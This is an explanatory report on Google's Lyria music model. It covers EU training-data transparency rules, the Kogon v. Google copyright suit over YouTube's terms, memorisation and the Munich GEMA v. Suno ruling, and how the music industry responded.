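The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission released the form for these summaries in July 2025, in *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). Lyria 3 was released in February 2026, too late to qualify for the 2027 deadline. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and companies that don't comply risk fines.

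Google doesn't appear to have published a summary for Lyria under these rules. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) tracks 80 published summaries and lists another 46 models that the lab thinks should have one, but Lyria is on neither list. Google has published summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4, and its video model Veo 3.1 is among the 46 without one.

That doesn't necessarily mean Google has broken the law. The duty applies to general-purpose models, and Google could argue that a model that only makes music is too specialised to count. Others could also argue the opposite, since the tracker includes image and video generators, which are specialised too. But it lists no dedicated music generators from any company, so the gap isn't unique to Google.

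Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated in July, covers Gemini 3 Pro and models based on it. It describes their audio training data as recorded sound, "including speech recordings and sound effects", and doesn't mention Lyria or YouTube.

A similar form for Lyria would require Google to say whether it had commercial licences from rights holders, whether it collected music from websites, and whether it used data from its other services. The answer on licences would be only yes or no, so Google could answer "yes" whether it had one contract with a small stock library or deals with every major label.

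The form would reveal even less about the amount of music. It has three broad bands for the size of audio data, and the middle one, 10,000 to 1 million hours, would cover all four datasets in the table above.

In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it collected data from, although the form asks for them. The group gave the Gemini 3 Pro summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. A Lyria summary written the same way could confirm that Google used YouTube, but a musician couldn't tell from it whether Google had used a particular song.

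## Do YouTube's terms let Google train on musicians' uploads?

YouTube's terms may let Google train on songs that musicians uploaded themselves. Google's argument is weaker for songs that reached YouTube through a distributor, or whose uploader didn't own all the rights. The question is central to *Kogon v. Google*, which a group of musicians filed in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois on 6 March 2026. The court had not ruled on it as of 23 July 2026.

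### Who is suing

The plaintiffs are ten independent musicians and a company that releases one band's music. The *Complaint* (2026) filed by their law firm, Loevy & Loevy, describes both full-time professionals and people with other jobs. Magnus Fiennes has composed more than 240 hours of music, including the score for the BBC series "Death in Paradise". Sam Kogon earns money from songs for film and television. David Woulard is a Chicago firefighter who sings in the band Attack the Sound. Stan and James Burjek are a father and son who record at home. The others are the Atlanta producer Michael Mell and the four members of Directrix, a Chicago band.

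Music Business Worldwide reported that all of them except Kogon had already sued Suno and Udio. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) reports three earlier class actions by the group.

The musicians want to represent thousands of other independent artists, which they define to include small labels and the estates of dead songwriters. They propose 15 overlapping groups, based on the type of right and whether the owner had registered the work with the US Copyright Office. Owners of registered works could claim damages set by statute without proving what they lost, while owners of unregistered works could claim only their actual losses and Google's profits.

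The proposed copyright groups exclude works that Google used under a written agreement "expressly" allowing AI training. The musicians evidently don't think that accepting YouTube's general terms counts as such an agreement.

### The claims and Google's answers

Google asked the court on 8 June to dismiss the whole case (Google, 2026). The table groups the complaint's main claims and gives Google's main response to each.

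| Subject | What the musicians allege | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Google copied their recordings, lyrics and compositions for training, and shared copies with contractors | The musicians gave permission when they accepted YouTube's terms |
| Ownership information | Google's training process removes artist names, titles and identification codes | They don't say what information each file contained or how its removal harmed them |
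| False ownership information | ProducerAI names its users as the creators of songs that draw on the musicians' work | Showing a user's own name doesn't falsify anyone else's |
| Access controls | Google or its suppliers defeated the encryption on services such as Spotify and Apple Music | Google already had the music through YouTube |
| Infringement by users | Google helps users make and spread songs that copy protected work, and profits from this | They identify no such song, and Google didn't encourage anyone to make one |
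| False endorsement | Listeners may think that an artist named in a prompt approved the result | They identify no confused listener, and their voices aren't widely known |
| False advertising | Google misled customers about its right to use the training music | They don't show that its statements cost them any business |
| Voices | Google extracted "voiceprints" and used singers' voices without the written consent that Illinois law requires | They identify no point at which it did either |

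The musicians also bring Illinois claims for deceptive business practices and unjust enrichment, based on much the same facts.

The first row, on copying, matters most because the licence is Google's only argument there that applies to every plaintiff, while it makes several separate arguments against most of the other claims. Google also argues that Mell and Directrix hadn't registered their works when they sued. US law normally requires registration first, so their copyright claims could fail for now even if the licence doesn't cover training. They could probably fix that by registering the works and suing again. If Judge Sunil Harjani rejects the licence argument, the other musicians' central claims should survive.

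### Could Google have asked first?

The musicians argue that Google had less excuse than a start-up for training without permission, because it already ran Content ID. Rights holders who supply reference recordings to Content ID must give the title, artist and record label. When an upload matches, the rights holder can block the video, collect advertising revenue from it or track its audience.

Loevy & Loevy conclude that Google could have used this information to seek licences, but copied instead because that was "faster and cheaper". They also allege, without offering direct evidence, that Google trained its models on music from the same system. This allegation is more serious because artists supplied those recordings to protect their work from unauthorised use.

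Content ID shows that Google could find the owners of many recordings, which undermines any claim that asking their permission was impossible. This would also help the musicians argue that Google infringed knowingly. But the owners might not agree to a price, and Content ID doesn't include every independent artist.

The law firm Loevy & Loevy goes further in its press release, *Independent Musicians Sue Google Over Creation and Distribution of AI Music*, which says Google "launders" tracks of their copyright identification through Content ID. The complaint instead alleges that Google removes this information while preparing recordings for training.

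Google might even benefit from a rule that required licences. Complete Music Update, a music trade publication, points out that Google's contracts with the industry would give it an advantage over start-ups that had yet to negotiate any.

### What the licence says

YouTube's 2019 terms give YouTube a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable license" to use what people upload, including the right to reproduce it and "prepare derivative works" from it. "Non-exclusive" means that musicians can still license the same song to others, and "royalty-free" means that the license itself doesn't entitle them to payment.

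The disagreement is about the next few words, which allow use "in connection with the Service and YouTube's (and its successors' and Affiliates') business". The terms define affiliates as the other companies in the Alphabet group.

Each side emphasises a different half of that phrase. According to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026), the musicians told the court that the licence covers use "in connection with the service", not the training of a competing music generator. Google emphasises "business". Its motion quotes the 2008 and 2012 terms with an ellipsis between "in connection with" and "YouTube's", which removes the reference to the service.

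Google's reading has the advantage of simplicity. Training requires copies, the licence permits copying, and Lyria is part of Google's business. Both sides accept that Google LLC also runs YouTube, so it is hard to argue that the permission went to the wrong company. Google said in its July reply that narrowing the licence would conflict with its plain terms, according to MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads* (2026).

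But this reading has almost no limit. If "business" means anything an Alphabet company does, Google could sell an uploaded album as its own product and pay the musician nothing. Few people would expect that from the terms of a video site. Courts often enforce terms that nobody reads, but if Harjani finds the wording ambiguous, he may need evidence of what the parties took it to mean, which would be a good reason not to decide the question this early.

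The musicians' reading fits the reason people use YouTube, but the musicians still have to give the word "business" some meaning. They could argue that "and" requires a use to be connected with both the service and the business. Google can reply that the phrase lists two permitted areas. The clause's only example, promoting and redistributing the service, slightly favours the musicians, although an example doesn't normally set a limit.

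Even if the licence is limited to the YouTube service, it might allow some training, because Lyria powers Dream Track, a tool within YouTube. The licence could arguably cover a model built for Dream Track but not the use of that model to make songs in the Gemini app. Google can hardly separate these uses if it trained one model for both.

The musicians also cite rules in YouTube's terms against downloading or copying music without permission. These rules are weak evidence because they restrict YouTube's users, not Google.

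Google relies on two earlier cases in which judges used YouTube's terms to dismiss claims. In one, *Business Casual v. YouTube* (2022), the judge applied the same licence language and the general rule that someone who grants a licence can't sue over what it permits. Neither case was about AI training, so they support the validity of the licence more than Google's reading of what it covers.

Some of the musicians accepted the 2008 or 2012 version of YouTube's terms, long before Lyria existed. Those terms may still cover AI training, because a broadly worded licence can cover technology that nobody had in mind when it was written. Google also argues that the musicians agreed to be bound by later versions.

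### Distributors and shared songs

The licence can bind only people who agreed to it, or whose representatives had authority to agree for them. Google told the court that the plaintiffs uploaded their audio files "directly", but the parts of the complaint it cites don't establish this. They mostly say the music is "commercially distributed" on YouTube and other services. Directrix used a distributor, EmuBands. The complaint's list of services for Mell doesn't include YouTube, although the complaint says elsewhere that the plaintiffs' works were available there.

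Complete Music Update presumes that the contracts that labels and distributors negotiate with YouTube don't give Google such wide rights to train AI. It also notes that many independent artists have a distributor supply their songs to YouTube's music app and Content ID, but upload their own videos under the general terms.

The same song may therefore be on YouTube under two different agreements. If Google trained on the distributor's copy, the musician could argue that the distributor's contract applies. Google could reply that the musician had separately licensed the song by uploading it in a video. Nobody outside Google knows which copy it used, if it used either.

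US law usually lets one co-owner of a copyright grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, although that person must share any profits with them. If one band member uploads a song that all the members own together, the licence granted to YouTube may therefore be valid even if the others didn't agree to it.

YouTube's terms don't help Google when different people own the recording and the composition. A singer who uploads a cover version may own the recording, but can't license the songwriter's melody and lyrics without permission. A fan who uploads a favourite song without permission can't license either.

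According to MLex, the musicians denied that they had personally uploaded any work or had authority to bind every rights owner. They also disputed that they had accepted the version of the terms Google relies on. These are factual questions, and the answers could differ for each song. That makes it harder for Google to win on every claim at this stage, but it could also make it harder for the musicians to bring a class action later, since that depends on many people having similar claims.

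### Is there proof that Google used their songs?

The musicians have no direct proof that Google trained on their music. They point to the size of the datasets used to train Google's earlier models and argue that Google would almost inevitably have included music by working artists like them.

Complete Music Update criticises Google for using its secrecy about the training data against the musicians. Shopifreaks' *Independent musicians sue Google over claims it used their YouTube uploads* (2026) cites The Verge's view that Google is refusing to say whether it trained Lyria on YouTube in order to preserve deniability during the case.

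The lack of proof is less damaging at this stage because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally accepts a complaint's factual allegations if they are plausible. Google also argues that the case should fail even if it did train on these songs.

If the case continues, the musicians can ask for Google's training records. Loevy & Loevy say those records would show whether each song was in the training data. A musician whose songs weren't in the data would have no claim for copying, however the court reads the licence.

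### Missing names and broken locks

A commercial music file usually carries information such as the artist's name, the title and a code that identifies the recording. US law forbids anyone from removing this information if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help or hide infringement. The musicians allege that Google removed the information when it cut recordings into clips and converted them into training data.

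The conversion plausibly discarded such details, but this alone doesn't break the law. Google says it applied an automatic process to everything, without aiming to conceal infringement. It also argues that the musicians lack standing, meaning they haven't shown a concrete injury that a federal court can address. The musicians don't point to a lost sale or licence that resulted from the missing information.

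In their claim about access controls, the musicians allege that Google or its suppliers defeated the encryption on Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal, Amazon Music and Deezer, but they name no tool or supplier. Google's reply that it already had the music through YouTube doesn't fully answer the allegation, because it could still have copied songs from other services. But the musicians weaken their own claim by arguing elsewhere in the complaint that Google, unlike a start-up, didn't need to copy music from outside services because it owned YouTube.

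YouTube creators have done better against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, than against Google. A California judge let them continue a lawsuit accusing ByteDance of copying millions of YouTube videos to train AI, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had harmed them and bypassed some of YouTube's technical protections. Google can easily argue that its own case is different, since it controls those protections.

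### What *Cox v. Sony* changes

The Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026, less than three weeks after the musicians sued. It held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can show that intent by proving either that the company encouraged the infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement.

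The musicians' claim looks weak after *Cox* because they had written it around a looser test. They alleged that Google supplied the tools knowing that users might make infringing songs, and cited Google's admission that its filters might not catch everything. But knowing that a filter is imperfect is very different from intending people to infringe. The musicians also haven't identified a song that a user made unlawfully.

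The ruling doesn't affect the claim that Google itself infringed by copying music for training. It also doesn't settle the vicarious infringement claim, which depends on whether Google could control its users' conduct and profited directly from it. Google disputes both points.

### Voiceprints and Magenta RealTime

Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint, a record of the features that distinguish one person's voice. The musicians argue that Google couldn't have trained Lyria to generate "gravelly" or "breathy" vocals without making voiceprints of real singers. They seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

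In a footnote, Google accepts that the YouTube licence doesn't cover the voiceprint claim, because Illinois law requires a separate, specific release. It argues instead that federal copyright law overrides the claim because the musicians are really objecting to the use of their recordings.

Google also argues that no voiceprints existed. A model can learn what a breathy voice sounds like from many singers without storing a profile that identifies any of them. Harjani accepted similar reasoning in 2024. He dismissed a claim that X had scanned a user's face by computing a digital code for a photo, because the code could describe the whole picture without measuring the face.

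The musicians' best evidence is ProducerAI's privacy notice, which says the service may extract a "biometric voiceprint" from a vocal recording. Google replies that the notice applies to recordings ProducerAI's users upload, not to training data. The distinction is reasonable, but the notice does show that Google has the technology to extract voiceprints.

Google's argument about Magenta RealTime, its open music model, is less careful. In the introduction to its filing, Google says the complaint describes a "model sharing Lyria's architecture" that contains "no trace of voiceprints". The musicians alleged neither. They only repeated Google's description of the model as the "open-weights cousin" of Lyria RealTime, the version for live music. Google uses this narrower description itself later in the filing.

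The published designs support only that narrower description. Both live models predict audio tokens, whereas Lyria 3 uses latent diffusion. Magenta RealTime was also trained mostly on instrumental music, so finding no singers' voiceprints in it would be very weak evidence that Lyria 3, which generates vocals, contains none.

The musicians also rely too heavily on comparisons with other models. They say Lyria was trained to predict audio tokens, which is how MusicLM worked. They also use the gap in quality between Lyria 3 and Magenta RealTime to measure what Google gained from copyrighted songs. The training music may explain some of that gap, but the two models also differ in design and purpose.

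Journalists and voice actors made similar claims in May 2026, when they sued Google and several other companies in the same court over AI use of their voices, according to Law360's *Marin et al v. Alphabet, Inc. et al* (2026).

### Why Google hasn't argued fair use yet

Google mainly argues that it had permission. If the licence covers training, Google doesn't need fair use for these songs. When the musicians sued in March, Complete Music Update expected Google to argue fair use.

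Google also benefits from arguing the licence first, because a judge can read a contract at the start of a case, whereas fair use usually requires evidence. To decide fair use, US courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Google would probably have to disclose a good deal about Lyria's training to argue these points. It can still argue fair use if the case continues, and it would need fair use or another legal basis for any copyrighted music that no licence covers.

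US courts haven't reached a general answer on fair use and AI training. Three rulings show the main lines of disagreement:

- **Anthropic, June 2025.** In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California judge found that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.
- **Meta, June 2025.** In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another California judge also ruled for the AI company, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He warned that training without permission would often be illegal, since AI could flood a market with competing works.
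- **ROSS Intelligence, September 2026.** A federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that ROSS had no fair-use defence for copying Westlaw's legal summaries to build a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) therefore treats the larger question as open. Lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). None of the three rulings was about music, and none binds a federal judge in Illinois.

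The reasoning in the Meta case could help the musicians most. They allege that Lyria competes with them for work such as music for advertisements, podcasts and games, where buyers often need only 30 seconds. They would need evidence of lost sales or falling prices to make this persuasive. The Anthropic ruling could help Google if the company can show it obtained its training music lawfully, for example from YouTube's servers.

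### Where the case stands

The musicians filed their opposition to Google's motion in late June, and MLex reported Google's reply on 23 July 2026. Harjani had not ruled by that date, though he may have since.

Google asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent the musicians from filing the same claims again. He could instead dismiss the weaker claims and let the main copying claims continue, or give the musicians a chance to add missing details. Even if Google won completely on the licence, the ruling would apply only to music that someone with the necessary rights had placed under YouTube's terms.

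## Can Lyria imitate an artist or repeat an existing song?

Lyria can imitate a musical style, and Google lets users ask it to. Google tries to stop the model from copying a particular singer's voice or repeating an existing song, but it admits that its safeguards may fail and hasn't said how often they do. In July 2026, a German court found that Suno, Lyria's main rival, had reproduced six well-known songs. No court has made such a finding about Lyria.

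### Style, voice and song

Copyright generally doesn't protect a style. Anyone can write a slow jam with falsetto vocals and soft electric piano, even if it reminds listeners of a famous singer. But it can be hard to separate a style from a song. In 2015 a US jury found that "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", and many musicians complained that the two songs shared little more than a feel.

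Copyright doesn't protect the sound of a person's voice either, but other laws may. Many US states let people object to the commercial use of their identity. In 1988, a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue Ford over an advert that used a singer who sounded like her. Tennessee extended its law to AI imitations of voices in 2024. The musicians suing Google over Lyria have also made false-endorsement and voiceprint claims.

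Repeating a song is the clearest risk under copyright law. A track that reuses a protected melody or lyrics can infringe the copyright in the composition, even if the singer and instruments are new. The copyright in the recording is narrower, and in the United States it covers copying the recorded sounds but not a new performance that imitates them. Courts haven't settled how that rule applies to a model that learned from the original recording.

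### Google's safeguards

The Gemini app will still make a song if the prompt names an artist. Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Gemini takes the name as "broad creative inspiration" and aims for a similar style or mood, but they didn't explain how. Gemini may replace the name with a description of the genre, tempo and instruments before it sends the prompt to Lyria. That would be a sensible precaution if Lyria's training captions named artists, as the labels for Google's earlier Noise2Music model did, because the name alone could then steer Lyria towards that artist's sound.

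Once Lyria has generated a track, Google's output filters check it against existing content. Google hasn't said which songs they check against, or whether they compare recordings, melodies or lyrics. Software that only recognises recordings could miss a new performance of an old tune. Google also has to decide how similar a track can be to an existing song before the filters reject it. A stricter filter lets fewer copies through but rejects more harmless songs, since a great deal of pop music shares chord progressions and short melodic phrases.

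The last safeguard is a way to report tracks that may violate someone's rights. Yawili and Hamed Torres offered it because their approach "might not be foolproof". The rights holder has to come across a track before reporting it, and by then the user already has the song and may have posted it elsewhere.

Google's developer documentation for Lyria 3.5 describes an earlier check, in which safety filters examine every prompt and block those that ask for a particular artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics. This roughly follows the legal distinctions, since developers can still ask for a style. The documentation doesn't specify whether the filters also block prompts that supply the lyrics of an existing song. Google encourages users to write their own lyrics, so such a filter would have to distinguish original lyrics from copied ones.

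Google hasn't published an error rate for any of these checks. Google DeepMind's current Lyria page mentions its "latest privacy and safety features" but gives no test results.

### Why models repeat their training music

A music model can sometimes reproduce part of a recording from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. Training mostly teaches a model patterns that many recordings share, such as how a disco bassline moves. But if the same song appears many times in the data, the model can also reduce its training errors by learning that song's details.

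Hits are especially at risk of being repeated because a large dataset may contain the album version, several live versions, and dozens of covers and fan uploads. Google DeepMind removed duplicates from Lyria 3's training data, which should help, but software that finds identical files won't necessarily recognise two performances of the same song.

Google's researchers measured memorisation in MusicLM, their 2023 music generator. Agostinelli and colleagues gave the model information about recordings from its training set, in some tests including up to ten seconds of the music in coded form. They then checked whether its next five seconds matched the original:

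- Exact matches made up less than 0.2% of the examples, even with the full ten seconds.
- Approximate matches made up about 1%. The closest of these tended to be repetitive passages.

If the one per cent rate held across MusicLM's five million training clips, it would amount to 50,000 clips. However, few users would start by giving a model ten seconds of the song they wanted to hear. The test also used randomly chosen recordings, so it could have missed a much higher rate among famous songs. Google has published no such figures for Lyria 3, which works differently.

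A newer study, *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), found a more serious problem in Suno, which could generate music very close to a copyrighted song even when the prompt didn't contain the song's lyrics. The researchers assessed the similarity using both software and human listeners. Their result suggests that blocking exact lyrics isn't enough to prevent copying. It doesn't establish how often ordinary prompts lead to copies, so it can't be compared with MusicLM's 1%.

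### The songs in GEMA's case against Suno

The German court relied partly on that study. GEMA, which licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany, sued Suno in January 2025 over versions 3.5 and 4 of its music generator. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the same prompt repeatedly for each of six songs, according to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026).

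| Song | Best-known performer | Times GEMA entered the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Helene Fischer | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | Alphaville | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | Boney M. | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | Alphaville | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Boney M. | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain only) | Lou Bega | 4 |

Each prompt contained the song's lyrics, its title and a general style such as disco, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA then chose one generated track per song as evidence.

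The judges played the originals and the generated tracks in court and studied the sheet music. They found all six songs recognisable. Suno's version of "Atemlos" had the same key and tempo as the original, a nearly identical chorus melody and the same build-up from section to section. Its version of "Daddy Cool" was simpler than the original but kept the question-and-answer pattern between verse and chorus.

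In *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA called Suno's songs "indistinguishable" from the originals. But the judges listed many changed notes and chords, and asked only whether an average listener would recognise a protected part of the song. The case covered only compositions, as GEMA made no claim about the original recordings or the singers' voices.

### Did Suno's model contain the songs?

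Suno accepted that it had trained on the six songs but denied that its model stored them. It argued that the model held only mathematical patterns and that GEMA's prompts had caused the similarities. In Suno's view, lyrics largely determine the rhythm and shape of a melody because they fix the number of syllables and where the stresses fall.

The court rejected this argument because the same words can fit very different tunes. "Amazing Grace", for example, can be sung to the tune of "The House of the Rising Sun". Lyrics may narrow the choice of rhythm, but they can't account for several sections of matching melody and harmony. The judges also ruled out chance and concluded that the model had memorised the songs.

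Suno had a better point about the repeated prompts. It generates two tracks for each prompt, so GEMA could choose its example of "Atemlos" from as many as 352. The court answered that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model towards a particular result. The law firm Morrison Foerster predicted in *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* that this part of the ruling would be a focus of any appeal.

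Even one close match in 352 is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model that had learned only general patterns would be very unlikely to produce most of a hit song. It is a poor basis for estimating how often users get copies, though. GEMA said other tracks infringed too, but didn't submit them for these six songs. Partly for this reason, the court dismissed GEMA's claim that Suno let the public retrieve the songs whenever they chose. It held instead that Suno had infringed a broader right to communicate the songs to the public.

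Suno also argued that its model was too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The judges replied that the model only had to hold six songs. A rough calculation supports them. At Stable Audio 3's rate of compression, six songs of three minutes come to:

6 songs × 180 seconds × 10.76 frames × 256 numbers ≈ 3 million numbers

The largest version of that model has 2.7 billion parameters, about 900 times as many. Parameters don't store music one number at a time, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. But a model far too small to hold millions of songs can still have room for a few famous ones.

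### When a model counts as a copy

Munich Regional Court I then held that a memorised song is legally a copy if the model can reproduce it recognisably, even if the song isn't stored in one identifiable place in the model. It compared the model to an MP3, which discards some of the sound but still lets people hear the song. The court therefore found that Suno had made unlawful copies by storing its model on servers in Germany.

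The court accepted that the EU exception for copying works to analyse them can cover preparing a training set, but not copies that remain in the finished model. Suno couldn't have used the exception anyway, because it had bypassed a technical measure YouTube uses to prevent downloads. The court also held Suno responsible for the infringing songs, rather than the person who typed the prompt.

An English court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Whether a trained model contains copies of its training data is therefore still disputed in Europe.

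### How a German court reached training in the United States

Suno trained its models in the United States and argued that a German court had no authority over that training. But German law lets collecting societies such as GEMA bring all their claims against one infringer in a single court, even if the infringements happened in different places. The judges applied this rule to infringements abroad. An individual musician couldn't rely on it, because it covers only collecting societies.

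The court then applied US copyright law and rejected Suno's fair-use defence. According to Morrison Foerster, the Munich judges distinguished the case from the US rulings that favoured AI companies because Suno's model could produce songs substantially similar to the ones it was trained on. They also considered how Suno had obtained the recordings.

The judgment orders Suno to stop copying the six songs in the United States to train music models without GEMA's consent. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Suno must also pay damages, including for the US training, but only for four of the songs, because the damages order excludes the two Alphaville songs.

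The Munich judges noted that a state can enforce its judgments abroad only with the other state's consent, and US courts don't have to accept a German court's view of fair use. GEMA's chairman, Ralf Weigand, was therefore too optimistic when he said that the society could now enforce its rights in countries including the United States.

### Appeals

The judgment wasn't final when the court issued it. Suno disagreed with it and said it would consider an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). OpenAI has already appealed a similar ruling from November 2025, in which the same Munich court found that OpenAI had stored and reproduced song lyrics. If the higher court decides that a model doesn't contain copies, its decision will weaken much of the reasoning against Suno.

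The EU's highest court is also considering how copyright applies to AI in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google. An adviser to the court was due to give an opinion on 3 September 2026. The court's ruling could change how German judges interpret the exception for analysing works.

### What the ruling could mean for Google

Google wasn't part of the Suno case, and the judgment doesn't establish that Lyria has memorised any song. To win a similar case against Google, GEMA would need to show that Lyria could produce a recognisable version of a protected song and that the song had been in the training data. Suno admitted that the songs were in its training data, but Google hasn't disclosed whose music it used. Google's output filters would also make it harder to prove that Lyria could reproduce a song, since they may block the tracks GEMA would need as evidence.

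If GEMA could show both, Lyria's design would offer Google little protection. Suno combines a model that predicts tokens with a diffusion model, and the court saw no reason why either type couldn't memorise music. Filters can prevent infringing songs from reaching users, but on the court's reasoning a copy inside a model stored in Germany is itself an infringement. Complying with the EU's AI Act wouldn't be a defence, as Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) points out, so Google couldn't avoid liability just by publishing a summary of Lyria's training data.

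Google would be in a stronger position than Suno on how it obtained the music, because it owns YouTube and presumably didn't have to bypass the site's protections. But bypassing them was a separate reason for ruling against Suno. Lawful access wouldn't excuse a memorised copy, though a licence from GEMA that covered AI training would.

The prompts that Lyria 3.5 blocks only partly resemble what the Munich court found Suno liable for, though Constantin (2026), in *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*, described the two as close. GEMA's test prompts contained full lyrics, so a filter that recognised the lyrics would have blocked them. But the case did not concern voice imitation, and Suno's infringement lay in the melodies and harmonies it generated. Google can check Lyria's melodies and harmonies only after the model has made the song.

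Suno told the court that it too now blocks word-for-word copyrighted lyrics and restricts artists' names in prompts. GEMA replied that these measures weren't in place when it sued, and that they wouldn't remove a memorised song from the model.

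## How did the music industry respond?

The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, said almost nothing in public about Lyria 3. Most of the criticism came from independent musicians and the trade press, and most of the praise from artists who work with Google. No label appears to have announced a licence that covers the model. At the same time, the majors were either suing Suno and Udio, two of Google's smaller rivals, or signing licences with them.

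### The major labels' silence

Universal had a chance to comment two weeks after the launch, on 5 March 2026, when its executives spoke to investors at length about AI. The chief executive, Lucian Grainge, named Udio, Stability AI, Klay Vision, Splice and NVIDIA as partners, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more*. Google wasn't on the list. An analyst asked whether the streaming services had the rights to launch their own AI products, which is an open question for YouTube. Grainge didn't answer, as Complete Music Update's *Lucian is the hostess with the mostess* (2026) pointed out.

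Grainge was friendly towards YouTube that month. *The right side of history* (Cohen, 2026), a letter from YouTube's head of music to its music partners, quoted him as "energized" by the growth AI could bring artists and songwriters. He was commenting on AI in general, and the letter doesn't mention Lyria.

The labels' contracts with YouTube may explain why they kept quiet. Universal agreed to a new one in October 2025 with "guardrails" around AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has struck a new YouTube deal that includes ‘guardrails’ around AI*. The terms aren't public, but they may restrict what Google can do with Universal's recordings or give the label a way to object in private.

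Money may be another reason. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025, according to Cohen, so a label risks far more by fighting Google than by fighting a start-up. Money can't be the whole explanation, because Universal pulled its music from TikTok for three months in 2024, partly over AI. No label has confirmed either reason.

Collecting societies have also focused on Suno. GEMA won its case against the company in Munich, and Denmark's Koda and Canada's SOCAN have also sued it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Interspace Music's *NMPA Inks AI Licensing Deals with Udio and Klay* reports that the main US publishers' association has signed licences with Udio and Klay. None of these cases or licences involves Lyria.

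### What musicians who use Lyria like about it

Google's best-known supporter is François K, a DJ and producer who has been making a song with Lyria. He praised the model's "fidelity and musicality" in comments quoted by Music Business Worldwide. He also said that, for him, using AI is never just clicking one button. He treats it as one of many tools and values it because it lets him refine ideas precisely.

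Yung Spielburg, a Grammy-winning producer, used Lyria while composing and producing the score for *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short film by Google DeepMind. Google also gives other producers and songwriters experimental tools through its Music AI Sandbox in exchange for feedback, which Google says helped shape Lyria 3.

These musicians see AI as an instrument that still needs a skilled player. Cohen made the same argument to YouTube's partners, quoting chief executive Neal Mohan's statement that AI will remain "a tool for expression, not a replacement". Cohen also compared AI to earlier upheavals that the industry got through by working together.

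The argument is stronger for professionals in a studio than for Gemini app users, most of whom type a sentence and accept or reject the result. The endorsements also come from people Google chose to feature. They are good evidence that some experienced producers find Lyria useful, but they are little evidence of what most working musicians think.

### What critics object to

The critics' first complaint is that Google trained Lyria on musicians' work without asking or paying them. A group of independent musicians sued Google over this in March, and the trade press sharply criticized the company in June, when it argued that YouTube's terms gave it permission. Music 3.0's *If You Upload To YouTube You Give Consent For AI Training* (2026) says that nobody, perhaps not even YouTube, seemed to know about this permission until it became a convenient argument in court.

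Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* described the argument as bad for YouTube's reputation even if it succeeded, because the company had spent years courting musicians and promising to develop AI "together with our music partners". The headline went too far in adding that musicians could do nothing, since the judge hadn't accepted Google's reading, but the complaint about broken promises doesn't depend on the ruling.

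Complete Music Update had argued in March that even if Google had permission from the large labels it deals with directly, that wouldn't help independent artists whose music it might also have used.

Critics also object that Lyria competes with the people it may have learned from. The Decoder doubted Google's description of the feature as "for fun", because AI songs had already reached the streaming charts. When Google suggested Lyria 3 Pro for vlogs, podcasts and tutorial videos, Music Business Worldwide saw a challenge to Epidemic Sound, which sells royalty-free background music. EMARKETER's *Google’s Lyria 3 could disrupt stock music and licensing markets* made a similar forecast about advertising, since brands that can generate a track to fit a video have less reason to buy one from a stock library or hire a composer. Neither publication gave sales figures to support its prediction.

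### Where the labels' lawsuits stand

Universal, Sony and Warner sued both Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. They have since taken different paths:

| Label | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing, now in two cases | Settled in October 2025 and agreed a licence |
| Warner | Settled in November 2025 and agreed a licence | Agreed a licence in late 2025 |
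| Sony | Still suing, now in two cases | Still suing, now in two cases |

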